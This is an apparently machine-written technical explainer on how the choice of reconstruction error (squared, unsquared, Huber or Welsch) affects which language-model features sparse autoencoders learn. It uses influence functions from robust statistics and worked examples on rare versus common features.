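# How the reconstruction error used to train sparse autoencoders decides which features they find

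## Sparse autoencoders and the error they minimise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal workings of a larger one, usually a language model, to break them into parts that a person can interpret. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, which expresses each data point as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million directions on OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

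Training an SAE adjusts its dictionary until sums of the dictionary's directions reproduce the larger network's internal state as closely as possible. The error is nearly always measured as squared distance. Other measures are available, and they differ in how much one badly reconstructed data point counts against many slightly wrong ones. Since no dictionary of practical size can hold everything a large model represents, the measure of error helps determine what the dictionary leaves out.

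### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written x. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the activation has 2,304 coordinates.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting an activation one coordinate at a time mostly fails. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that the network uses to represent something, such as the text being in French. A feature's coefficient is how strongly it is present in a given activation.

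A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare. The features' directions overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. In the smallest case, two features share a single number, which one feature raises and the other lowers. Positive values then indicate the first feature and negative values the second, and the reading is wrong only when both are present. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that such a readout approaches perfect accuracy as the two features become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

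Features that share a space interfere with each other less when the space has more dimensions. The usual measure of overlap between directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude, so a network can add a great many directions before they interfere badly.

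Superposition in language models is still an inference. Neurons with several meanings are consistent with it, but Shi and colleagues point out that a network with perfectly orthogonal features would also have such neurons if its features did not line up with them. Not every representation is clearly a single direction, either. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

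### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE first computes one coefficient for each direction in its dictionary:

c = ReLU(E(x − b) + t)

Here E is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, b and t are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. An entry becomes active when its row of E matches the activation well enough to clear its offset. For most entries, on most tokens, the coefficient is zero. The decoder then adds up the active entries:

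x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_M d_M

The directions d₁ to d_M are the dictionary entries, and M is larger than the number of coordinates in x, often 32 times larger or more. Whether a given entry matches a feature of the network is a separate matter, since nothing in the two equations forces it to. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective for this design, which training minimises on average over tokens:

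‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M)

The first term is the squared error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the active coefficients. This penalty makes the coefficients too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true coefficient is 1 and λ is 1, the loss (1 − c)² + c is lowest at c = ½, so the SAE's coefficient is half the true one. Two later designs avoid this. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps only the k largest coefficients for each token and drops the penalty. JumpReLU, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active coefficients instead of their sum. Both designs keep the squared error.

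### How much each token counts

To compare errors, write e = x − x̂ for the error vector of one token and r for its length, the error size. The objective then takes a general form, again as an average over tokens:

ρ(r) + λS(c)

S is the sparsity penalty, which is absent for TopK, and ρ is a function that turns the size of an error into a loss. Squared error uses ρ(r) = r², and unsquared error uses ρ(r) = r. Huber's error is quadratic in r up to a cutoff δ and linear above it.

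Training uses gradients, so the slope of ρ matters more than its value. The gradient of r with respect to the reconstruction x̂ is −e/r, a vector of length one. By the chain rule, the gradient of ρ(r) is −ρ′(r)e/r. A training step goes against the gradient, so each token pulls its reconstruction straight towards x, and the choice of ρ affects only the length of that pull, ρ′(r).

| Error | ρ(r) | Length of gradient | at r = 0.5 | at r = 50 |
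|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r² | 2r | 1 | 100 |
| Unsquared | r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, δ = 2 | r²/2 up to δ, then δ(r − δ/2) | r up to δ, then δ | 0.5 | 2 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying ρ by a constant has the same effect as changing λ. Under squared error, a token with error size 50 pulls as hard as a hundred tokens with error size 0.5. Under unsquared error it pulls as hard as one of those tokens, and under this Huber error as hard as four. Statisticians describe the resulting shift in the whole fit with influence functions, which give how fast a fitted quantity changes when one chosen point replaces a tiny share of the data.

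It is easy to slide from "large errors count more" to "large activations count more", and the second statement is wrong as it stands. The weight depends on r, the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Take an activation of length 200 that the SAE reconstructs to within 0.5, and another of length 12 of which it misses 5. Under squared error the first pulls with length 1 and the second with length 10. The large activation pulls very little, because the dictionary already accounts for almost all of it. (Under unsquared error both pull with length 1, so a well-reconstructed token keeps relatively more of its say.)

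Activation size affects training indirectly, in two ways. First, an SAE that misses a tenth of every activation makes errors in proportion to activation size, and a feature with no dictionary entry adds its whole coefficient to the error. Massive activations, which are values far above the rest on a few coordinates and a few tokens, can therefore dominate squared error until the dictionary covers them. Second, the gradient for a dictionary entry's direction equals the gradient for the reconstruction multiplied by that entry's coefficient, so strongly active entries move more. This factor is present for every choice of ρ and does not distinguish one error from another.

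Published formulas may not show which error a team used. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes SAEs for an open model from Meta, gives the unsquared length ‖x − x̂‖ but calls it the mean squared error. The placement of the square root also matters. Unsquared error takes the root for each token before averaging. Without a penalty, taking a single root of the average squared error would leave the best reconstruction unchanged, since whatever minimises a positive number also minimises its root.

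Sparse autoencoders are commonly trained with squared error. Anthropic's research notes *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) describe a typical lab recipe that combines squared error with a JumpReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty that levels off as coefficients grow. The team also scales its data by a single constant and clips large gradients, and both steps interact with the choice of error.

### What it means to recover a feature

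An SAE recovers a feature when one of its dictionary entries points in nearly the same direction as the feature and is active on the tokens where the feature is present. A small reconstruction error does not guarantee this. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active entry per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry in every direction, but it would reveal no structure.

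The most direct test uses synthetic data, for which the experimenter knows the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 entries, and counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of which were among the most common features.

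Korznikov and colleagues attribute the loss of rare features to the reconstruction objective. This is plausible, but they did not vary the error. In their other experiment, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, a closely related design that selects the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The way an SAE enforces sparsity can therefore greatly change how many features it recovers, so any comparison between two errors has to use the same sparsity method.

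Scoring rules also differ. The rule above can match two features to the same dictionary entry, whereas *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) pairs entries and features one to one, averages their cosine similarities, and also checks whether each entry is active on the right samples. In its data, features correlate and form hierarchies. The designs that recovered these features best reconstructed comparatively badly, and one design reconstructed well by exploiting the interference between features without learning the features themselves.

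The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers often train the same SAE again from a different random start and check which entries recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the entries of two runs one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. For an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of entries met this threshold. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK ones.

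Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a higher figure using a smaller model and a looser matching rule. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and on average an entry reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Entries that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less. Yet the unstable entries from different runs lay in much the same subspace. When an entry fails to reappear, the two runs may therefore have divided the same subspace along different axes, which is a milder failure than missing the subspace.

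Recurrence across training runs can mislead when used to compare reconstruction errors, because an objective that favours certain directions will favour them in every run. The resulting dictionary entries will recur whether or not the network uses them.

Interpretability scores are easier to obtain and are even weaker evidence. A language model reads texts on which an entry is active, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict which new texts will activate the entry. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with one component held at or near its random starting values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A high score is useful evidence that someone can describe when an entry is active, but it is little evidence that training found the network's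 own features.

### Fewer entries than features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their synthetic data 16,384 features and recommend training SAEs with 4,096 entries on it. They chose this mismatch because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer entries than the model has features. This assumption is widely shared, but nobody has counted the features in a language model. If it holds, at least three things can happen to a feature without its own entry. It can go missing, it can be blended into one entry with other features that tend to occur alongside it, or several entries can each cover part of it by accident.

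Some features must then compete for entries. A feature that is rare but strong when present may need the same entry as one that is common but weak, and ρ sets how many small errors on common tokens outweigh one large error on a rare token. The open question is how much this weighting determines which features an SAE finds, compared with the other differences between training runs.

The effect of reconstruction error on which features an SAE finds matters most when SAEs are used to discover concepts that nobody specified, the use in which they currently look strongest. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evaluations in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting or steering concepts named in advance. They argue that SAEs are better suited to discovery. Someone who uses an SAE this way has no list of concepts to check its features against, so they are unlikely to notice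 what the training objective left out.

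## Influence functions: how far one data point moves the fit

A token's gradient measures how strongly it pulls on an SAE during training. How far the token moves the trained dictionary also depends on the other tokens, which limit that movement. Influence functions account for both. They come from robust statistics, the study of how estimates react to unusual data. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats an estimate as a function of the whole data distribution and studies that function's first derivative.

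Let F be the distribution of the data and T(F) the quantity fitted to it, which could be a mean or a whole dictionary. Replace a small share ε of the data with copies of one point z, and call the new distribution F_ε. The influence function is the limit

IF(z) = lim [T(F_ε) − T(F)] / ε, as ε → 0

For small ε, the fit therefore moves by about ε × IF(z). A single point among n has ε = 1/n.

Most fits of interest minimise an average loss, and statisticians call these M-estimators. Write ℓ(x, θ) for the loss at data point x when the fitted quantity is θ, and ∇ℓ for its gradient with respect to θ. At the minimum the gradients average to zero. After the replacement they must average to zero again, at a new value θ_ε:

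(1 − ε) × [average of ∇ℓ(x, θ_ε) over F] + ε × ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives H × dθ/dε, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. (It also gives minus the average gradient at the old minimum, which is zero.) The second term gives ∇ℓ(z, θ). Solving for dθ/dε yields

IF(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, proves the one-dimensional version under mild conditions. The gradient measures how strongly the data point z pushes the fit to change, and the Hessian measures how strongly the rest of the data limits that change. Both depend on the error function ρ, so changing ρ changes them both.

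### Mean, median and Huber's estimate

The mean minimises squared error. Its Hessian is constant, and its influence function is simply z minus the mean, which has no upper limit.

The median minimises the average of |x − θ|, whose gradient with respect to θ has size 1 for every point above or below the median. The average over a smooth distribution has a second derivative even though |x − θ| has a kink, and at the median it equals 2f, where f is the density there. Dividing the gradient's size by this second derivative gives an influence of 1/(2f) for points above the median and −1/(2f) for points below it. For a standard normal distribution, f is 0.399 at the median, so the influence is ±1.25.

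*Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992; first published in 1964) introduced estimates that lie between the mean and the median. A point's pull never exceeds the cutoff δ, and the Hessian is the share of the data within δ of the estimate. A point's influence is its pull divided by the Hessian. At the usual δ of 1.345, 82% of standard normal data lies within the cutoff, so the influence never exceeds 1.345/0.82, or 1.64.

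Suppose 9,999 points follow a standard normal distribution and someone adds one more. The estimates move by these amounts:

| Position of the added point | Mean | Huber, δ = 1.345 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.000125 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00016 | 0.000125 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00016 | 0.000125 |

Counting the points confirms the figure for the median. The median of 9,999 points is the 5,000th smallest. Adding one point above it moves the median to the midpoint between the 5,000th and the 5,001st, which are typically about 0.00025 apart. The shift is the same whether the new point is at 2 or at a million. The mean shifts by 0.1, which is ten times its ordinary random variation in a sample this large.

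The top row of the table shows that a point close to the centre moves the median more than it moves the mean. An estimate that limits the influence of distant points therefore gives relatively more influence to nearby ones.

The median is less precise than the mean when the data are clean, with about 1.6 times the variance on normal data, but a little contamination can reverse such a ranking. Nagy recounts an early twentieth-century dispute over how to measure spread, in which Fisher preferred the standard deviation, based on squared deviations, and Eddington preferred a version of the average absolute deviation. Fisher's estimate is about 12% more efficient on normal data. If 2 points in 1,000 come from a normal distribution three times as wide, that advantage disappears, and if 5% do, Eddington's estimate is about twice as efficient. Robust statistics mostly treats such distant points as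 contamination, but for an SAE they may be examples of a rare feature, in which case giving them little influence is a drawback.

Hampel's gross-error sensitivity is the largest influence that any single point can have. For standard normal data, it is infinite for the mean, 1.64 for Huber's estimate and 1.25 for the median. The breakdown point covers larger amounts of bad data. It is the smallest share of the data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far when replaced with chosen values. One point is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) cites Donoho and Huber's proof that no estimate of a centre can have a higher breakdown point if the estimate shifts along with the data.

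Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider this measure very pessimistic, because it counts only changes that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. They work out how many points someone would have to change to move an estimate by a given amount. By their formula, moving the median of 10,000 standard normal points by 0.1 requires changing about 400 of them, while the single point at 1,000 was enough to move the mean that far.

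For vectors, the median generalizes to the geometric median, or spatial median, which is the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If all of an SAE's entries were inactive, every reconstruction would be the same fixed vector b. Minimizing unsquared error would then set b to the geometric median, while minimizing squared error would set it to the mean. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the unit vectors from the geometric median towards the data points sum to zero, so this condition depends on each point's direction from the median but not its distance. The breakdown point is again one half, according to *The deepest point for distributions in infinite dimensional spaces* (2014).

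In high dimensions, this protection barely changes the influence of typical points. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations, nearly all points drawn from a standard normal distribution lie about 48 from the centre. Each of these has an influence of about 48 on both the mean and the geometric median. A point a million from the centre has an influence of a million on the mean but still only about 48 on the geometric median.

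### From a centre to a direction

An SAE mostly fits directions, and a distant point affects a direction differently from how it affects a centre. The simplest case is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line, or the larger subspace, with the smallest average squared distance to the data. The best line runs along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the data vary most.

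Critchley (1985), whom *Modal Principal Component Analysis* (2020) cites for the details, and Croux and Haesbroeck (2000) studied the influence function of a principal component. *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis* (2023) gives it in a compact form. Let z_k be the coordinate of the centred point z along component v_k, and σ_k² the variance of the data along it. The influence of z on component v_j is

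the sum over all k ≠ j of [z_j z_k / (σ_j² − σ_k²)] v_k

Each term multiplies two coordinates of z, so doubling the length of the point quadruples its influence on the direction but only doubles its influence on the mean. When two components have nearly the same variance, the denominator is small, and even a point of modest length can rotate them a long way.

The unsquared counterpart of PCA minimises the average distance from the points to the subspace. *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) analyses a common way to find this subspace, which repeats a least-squares fit, each time weighting every point by one over its distance to the current subspace.

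Two dimensions are enough to show what this changes. Take a line through the origin at angle φ to the first axis. The distance from z = (z₁, z₂) to the line is

|z₂ cos φ − z₁ sin φ|

At φ = 0, the derivative of half the squared distance is −z₁z₂. The derivative of the distance itself is −z₁ when z₂ is positive and +z₁ when z₂ is negative. Using the distance instead of its square therefore removes the size of the error, |z₂|, but leaves z₁, the point's coordinate along the line, which has no limit.

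For a numerical case, let the data be normal with variance 4 along the line and 1 across it, and give one extra point a share of 1 in 10,000. If that point lies at 45° to the line, it rotates the best-fitting line by these angles:

| Length of the point | Squared distance | Unsquared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1° | 0.02° |
| 100 | 9.2° | 0.17° |
| 1,000 | 44° | 1.7° |
| 10,000 | 45° | 45° |

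The fit based on unsquared distance resists the outlier for much longer, but then fails completely. In the last row, the line passes through one point and no longer follows the shape of the other 9,999. *A Novel M-Estimator for Robust PCA* (2011) warns that an average of unsquared distances, which works well for centres, can fail for subspaces because of a single distant outlier.

*Robust Principal Components by Casewise and Cellwise Weighting* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2024) uses a loss that levels off, so points far from the fitted subspace have no influence. Points close to the subspace but very far along it still have unbounded influence. Centofanti and colleagues call these good leverage points and consider them harmless, since they agree with the fitted subspace and mainly hold it in place. They may be less harmless in an SAE, where a few very strong tokens could set a dictionary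 entry's direction so firmly that weaker tokens do little to refine it.

### The pull on an SAE's dictionary

On a token with error vector e, suppose that dictionary entry d_i has coefficient c_i. The gradient of ρ(r) with respect to that entry is

−w e c_i, where w = ρ′(r)/r

The weight w is 2 for squared error and 1/r for unsquared error. Centofanti and colleagues' condition for the best subspace has the same form, but uses a point's coordinates inside the subspace instead of the coefficients.

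Because e has length r, the pull on the entry has length ρ′(r)c_i. Suppose an activation of length a consists of a feature with no entry of its own, and an existing entry has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it. The entry activates with a coefficient of about 0.2a and leaves an error of about 0.98a. Its pull is about 0.39a² under squared error and 0.2a under unsquared error. If a rises from 10 to 100, the pull grows a hundredfold under squared error, from 39 to 3,900, and tenfold under unsquared error, from 2 to 20. It also grows tenfold under Huber's error. The gradient for the encoder contains the factor x − b in place of c_i, so it grows at the same rates.

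Unsquared error therefore does not limit how much one token can change a dictionary. That influence is bounded only if ρ′(r) shrinks at least as fast as 1/r, as it does when the loss levels off, or if the activations themselves are bounded. Rescaling each data point to a fixed length bounds the activations, and *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent on the Grassmannian for Robust Low-Rank Subspace Recovery* (2014) describes this as a simple but powerful remedy.

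To convert a pull into a distance, hold all the coefficients fixed. Finding the best decoder under squared error is then ordinary least squares. For an entry that is rarely active at the same time as others, the influence of one token is

e c_i / (average of c_i² over all tokens)

The average includes the tokens on which the entry is inactive, so it is small for an entry that is rarely active. Suppose an entry is active on 1,000 tokens in a run of a million, always with a coefficient of 10. One of those 1,000 tokens, with an error of size 50, shifts the entry by 0.005. Since the entry has length 1, this is a rotation of at most 0.3°. If the entry were active on 100,000 tokens instead, the same token would shift it a hundredth as far. The shift therefore depends on the token's share of the tokens on which the entry is active.

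In high dimensions, unsquared error gives nearly the same formula, but with the token's own error size replaced by the typical error size on the entry's other active tokens. If that typical size is 5, the shift in the example falls from 0.005 to 0.0005. So when coefficients are fixed, the token's influence under squared error differs from its influence under unsquared error by the ratio of its own error size to the typical one. In actual training the encoder also adapts, so the exact result no longer holds.

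### Where the derivative misleads

An influence function describes small changes around one solution, but SAE training has many solutions. Some differ only in the order of their dictionary entries, which is harmless, but others have different entries. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of entries matched between two runs. A derivative at one solution gives no information about the others, or about when training would switch between them.

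PC1 can make such a switch. If the extra point in the two-dimensional data above lies exactly at right angles to PC1, one of its two coordinates is zero, so the influence function gives it zero influence on PC1 whatever its length. PC1 does stay where it was when the point has length 170. At length 180, however, the point adds enough variance at right angles to PC1 to make that the direction of greatest variance, and PC1 jumps by 90°.

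Features without a dictionary entry can be in the same position. If no entry is active on a feature's tokens, every c_i is zero, and those tokens don't move any dictionary entry, whatever the choice of ρ. Deciding whether the feature should have an entry then requires comparing the total loss of a dictionary that has one with that of a dictionary that doesn't.

A separate problem is that the Hessian H can have no inverse. If an entry is never active, its direction can change without affecting the loss, so the curvature there is zero and H can't be inverted. The same happens if training lets an entry grow longer while its coefficient shrinks to compensate. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of H, but this changes what the formula measures. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions in neural networks approximate what Bae and colleagues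 (2022) call the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this is how the current model would shift if training changed the weight of one example while keeping the model's outputs and parameters close to their present values. This differs from the result of retraining without that example.

Influence functions also assume an infinitesimal change to the data, and a feature is a finite one. A feature present on 100,000 of a billion tokens has a share of 1 in 10,000, the same as the extra point in the table of angles. Whether that is small enough for the influence function to be accurate depends on the feature's strength. At length 100, the influence function for squared distance predicts a rotation of 9.5° and the true rotation is 9.2°, but at length 1,000 it predicts 955° and the true rotation is 44°. The tokens of one feature also pull the fit in a common direction, so their effects add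 up, whereas the effects of unrelated tokens would partly cancel.

The growth rates are better supported than the predicted distances. A badly fitted token's pull grows quadratically in a under squared error and linearly in a under unsquared error. Both rates follow from the gradient alone, so they don't require a convex problem or an invertible Hessian.

### Tests in neural networks

Machine-learning researchers mostly use influence functions to trace a language model's behaviour back to its training examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test items that only the full model got right. If influence functions work, the sentences they rank highest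 for those items should be among those removed.

The top-ranked sentences often contained the construction or fact being tested, but the success rate varied widely. In the largest grammar model, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right construction for phrases like "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the best rate was 30%, while a standard keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the rate was 35% in one training corpus and 26% in another. Many of the misses were still relevant, such as a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee when the test sentence was about a boy who hurt himself. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed, although they note that influence estimates are sensitive to the seed.

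The choice of Hessian approximation affected the results. Of the three compared, the one that ignores curvature and uses only gradients was consistently the weakest. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was the most consistent. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that relying on any one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they want.

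These results carry over to SAEs only in part. The tests use language models, and they check whether influence functions find the right examples, which has little bearing on whether the predicted size of an effect is correct. Both Sindlinger and colleagues and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* normalise the gradients so that large ones do not dominate the ranking. That discards much of the information about size, where squared and unsquared error differ most. Sindlinger and colleagues also blame normalisation for the many short fragments among their top-ranked results for facts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

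## Which features earn a dictionary entry under each error

When there are more features than dictionary entries, the best dictionary uses its entries for the features where they lower the objective most. The reduction from a single entry depends on the error function ρ and, in a simple case, has an exact formula.

### The value of one entry

Suppose a feature is present on a share p of tokens, always with coefficient a. On those tokens the rest of the SAE leaves a background error of size s, at right angles to the feature. If the feature has no entry, the error size is √(a² + s²) by Pythagoras. An entry that reconstructs the feature exactly brings it down to s, and all other tokens stay as they were. The average loss falls by

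gain = p × [ρ(√(a² + s²)) − ρ(s)]

For squared error, the background cancels and the gain is p a². For unsquared error it is

p × (√(a² + s²) − s)

which is close to p a when a is far above s, and close to p a²/(2s) when a is far below it.

Under Huber's error, the gain is p a²/2 as long as the error size stays within the cutoff δ. If the background is within the cutoff but leaving out the feature pushes the error beyond it, the gain is p × [δ√(a² + s²) − δ²/2 − s²/2], which grows in proportion to a when a is large.

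Welsch's loss is a robust error that levels off completely. It is ρ(r) = (c²/2)(1 − exp(−r²/c²)), where c sets the scale at which it flattens. Its gain is

p × (c²/2) × exp(−s²/c²) × (1 − exp(−a²/c²))

The last factor never exceeds 1, so beyond a few multiples of c, a larger coefficient adds almost nothing.

These formulas leave out some details. A sparsity penalty lowers each gain, because it adds to the loss every time the entry is used. If the coefficient varies from token to token, squared error uses the average of a², which is the squared mean plus the variance. The learned offset b also slightly reduces the error from a missing feature by adding the feature's average to every reconstruction. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive the error from omitting a feature in a small network with such an offset. For a constant coefficient it is p a² − p² a², so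 the offset removes a tenth of the error at p = 0.1 and a negligible share for rare features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this effect when they trained an SAE with one entry on two independent features of size 1. The entry learned the first feature, and the offset picked up 0.2 of the second, which was present on 20% of samples.

### A common small feature against a rare large one

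Take three features, each with a background error of s = 1:

- A is common and small (p = 0.1, a = 1).
- B is rare and large (p = 0.0001, a = 50).
- C is rare and small (p = 0.0001, a = 1).

The table gives the gain from a dictionary entry for each feature, with δ = 2 for Huber's error and c = 2 for Welsch's loss. The last column gives the break-even frequency, the share of tokens on which B would have to be present for its entry to give the same gain as A's.

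| Error | A | B | C | Break-even frequency of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| Unsquared | 0.0414 | 0.0049 | 0.00004 | 0.00085 |
| Huber | 0.05 | 0.0098 | 0.00005 | 0.00051 |
| Welsch | 0.034 | 0.00016 | 0.00003 | 0.022 |

If only one entry is free, it goes to B under squared error and to A under the other three errors. The gains can be compared only within a row.

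The break-even frequencies amount to an exchange rate between size and frequency. B's coefficient is 50 times A's. Under squared error, B can be 2,500 times rarer than A before it loses its entry. Under unsquared error it can be 118 times rarer, and under Huber's error 195 times. Under Welsch's loss it can be only 4.5 times rarer, and a larger coefficient would not help, because B's gain per token is already at the ceiling. (An objective tilted towards badly reconstructed tokens would move the rate the other way, further in B's favour than squared error does.)

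A's gain is 1,000 times C's in every row. The two features have the same size and the same background, so their gains differ only through p, whatever ρ is. Changing the error can therefore help a rare feature get a dictionary entry only if the feature is also large. Whether the safety-relevant features of real models are like A, B or C is an empirical question.

The ranking under unsquared error also depends on the background error s. As s grows, the gain approaches p a²/(2s), which gives the same ranking as squared error if s is the same for every feature. In the example, B overtakes A once s reaches about 13. The two errors therefore disagree most when the SAE already reconstructs the rest of the token well.

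That condition may be uncommon. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, activations have an average length of 28 and features have typical coefficients of 4 to 5. If an SAE left 30% of the variance unexplained, the background error would be about 15, three times the size of a typical feature. For a feature of size a = 5 and a background error of s = 15, the exact unsquared gain per token is 0.81, and the approximation a²/(2s) gives 0.83. Unsquared error would then rank features of ordinary size almost as squared error does, and would give less weight only to features well above the background.

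The two errors still differ when the background error varies between tokens. For a feature with a = 5, the gain per token under unsquared error is 2.07 if the background error is 5 but only 0.25 if it is 50. Under squared error, the gain is 25 in both cases. Unsquared error thus favours features that occur on tokens the SAE already reconstructs well.

### Sharing out a whole dictionary

With many features and many entries, the best allocation under squared error is simple if the features don't interfere. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, prove that the objective then splits into separate terms, one per feature. They assume that features are at right angles and that each entry serves a single feature. The total loss is

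p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where nᵢ is the number of entries given to feature i and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on its tokens. If all features have the same size and need one entry each, a dictionary of N entries should cover the N most frequent. If sizes differ, the same reasoning picks the N largest values of p a², leaving the penalty aside.

Unsquared error doesn't split this way. Suppose two missing features, each with coefficient 1, always occur on the same tokens, and those tokens have no other error. Adding an entry for one feature lowers the error size from 1.41 to 1, and adding an entry for the other lowers it from 1 to 0, a gain more than twice as large. Under squared error, each entry lowers the error by 1. So under unsquared error, an entry's value depends on what else is missing, and an entry is worth more when it removes the last of a token's error. Huber's error and Welsch's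 loss behave similarly once errors are large enough. Ranking features by the gains in the table is therefore exact for squared error but only a first approximation for the others.

In either case, a feature gets an entry if its gain exceeds that of the least valuable feature that has one, which plays the role of A in the example. In a very wide dictionary, this threshold is low enough that both A and B get entries, and the choice of error affects only less valuable features.

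Features also compete for a limited number of dimensions inside the network, before anyone trains an SAE. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies once interference from other features is counted. At the minimum of the loss, features that share dimensions all have the same marginal value of capacity. A feature whose marginal value stays above that level even when it has a full dimension keeps the whole dimension, and a feature whose marginal value is below that level from the start gets no capacity.

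For a small network with quadratic activations, Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly for how much of a dimension each feature gets. Let λ be the common marginal level (not a sparsity penalty), v a feature's importance in the loss, and k its kurtosis, which is high when the feature is usually absent. The network gives the feature a full dimension if v > λ and ignores it if v < 2λ/(k − 1). If features are present on 1% of inputs, with a fixed size and random sign, k is 100, and features with importance between about λ/50 and λ share dimensions. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

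When features are rarely active, they can share dimensions with little added error, which can greatly increase how many a network represents. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for equally important features in d dimensions, each active with probability p. Without superposition, representing features lowers squared error by at most an amount of order p × d, or about p for each of d features. With a readout that raises each value to an odd power m, the reduction can reach order p × dᵐ if p is below about 1/dᵐ. For d = 10 and m = 3, that is roughly the reduction from representing 1,000 features instead of 10.

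A network can represent some features and almost omit others even when the features are identical. Guo and colleagues trained small networks on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one clearly represented and the other almost absent. Above a critical width, which grows roughly as the number of active features times a logarithm, the networks represented every feature. When frequencies differed, the most frequent features were the most likely to be represented. An SAE trained on such a narrow network could not find the missing features, whichever reconstruction error it used.

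### What synthetic tests show about size and frequency

The SAE experiments so far agree with these formulas on frequency but provide little evidence about the exchange rate. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, all four SAE designs missed most rare features. Frequencies spanned a factor of about 20,000, but every feature's coefficients came from the same distribution. The test therefore compares features like A with features like C. Since C is worth less than A under every error, squaring cannot be the specific cause of the result.

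A shortage of entries can't explain the missing features either, since these SAEs had enough for every feature. In a dictionary at the optimum described above, even the rarest feature would have had its own entry, because an unused entry adds nothing to the loss. Something in the encoder or the training process kept the SAEs from giving every feature its own entry.

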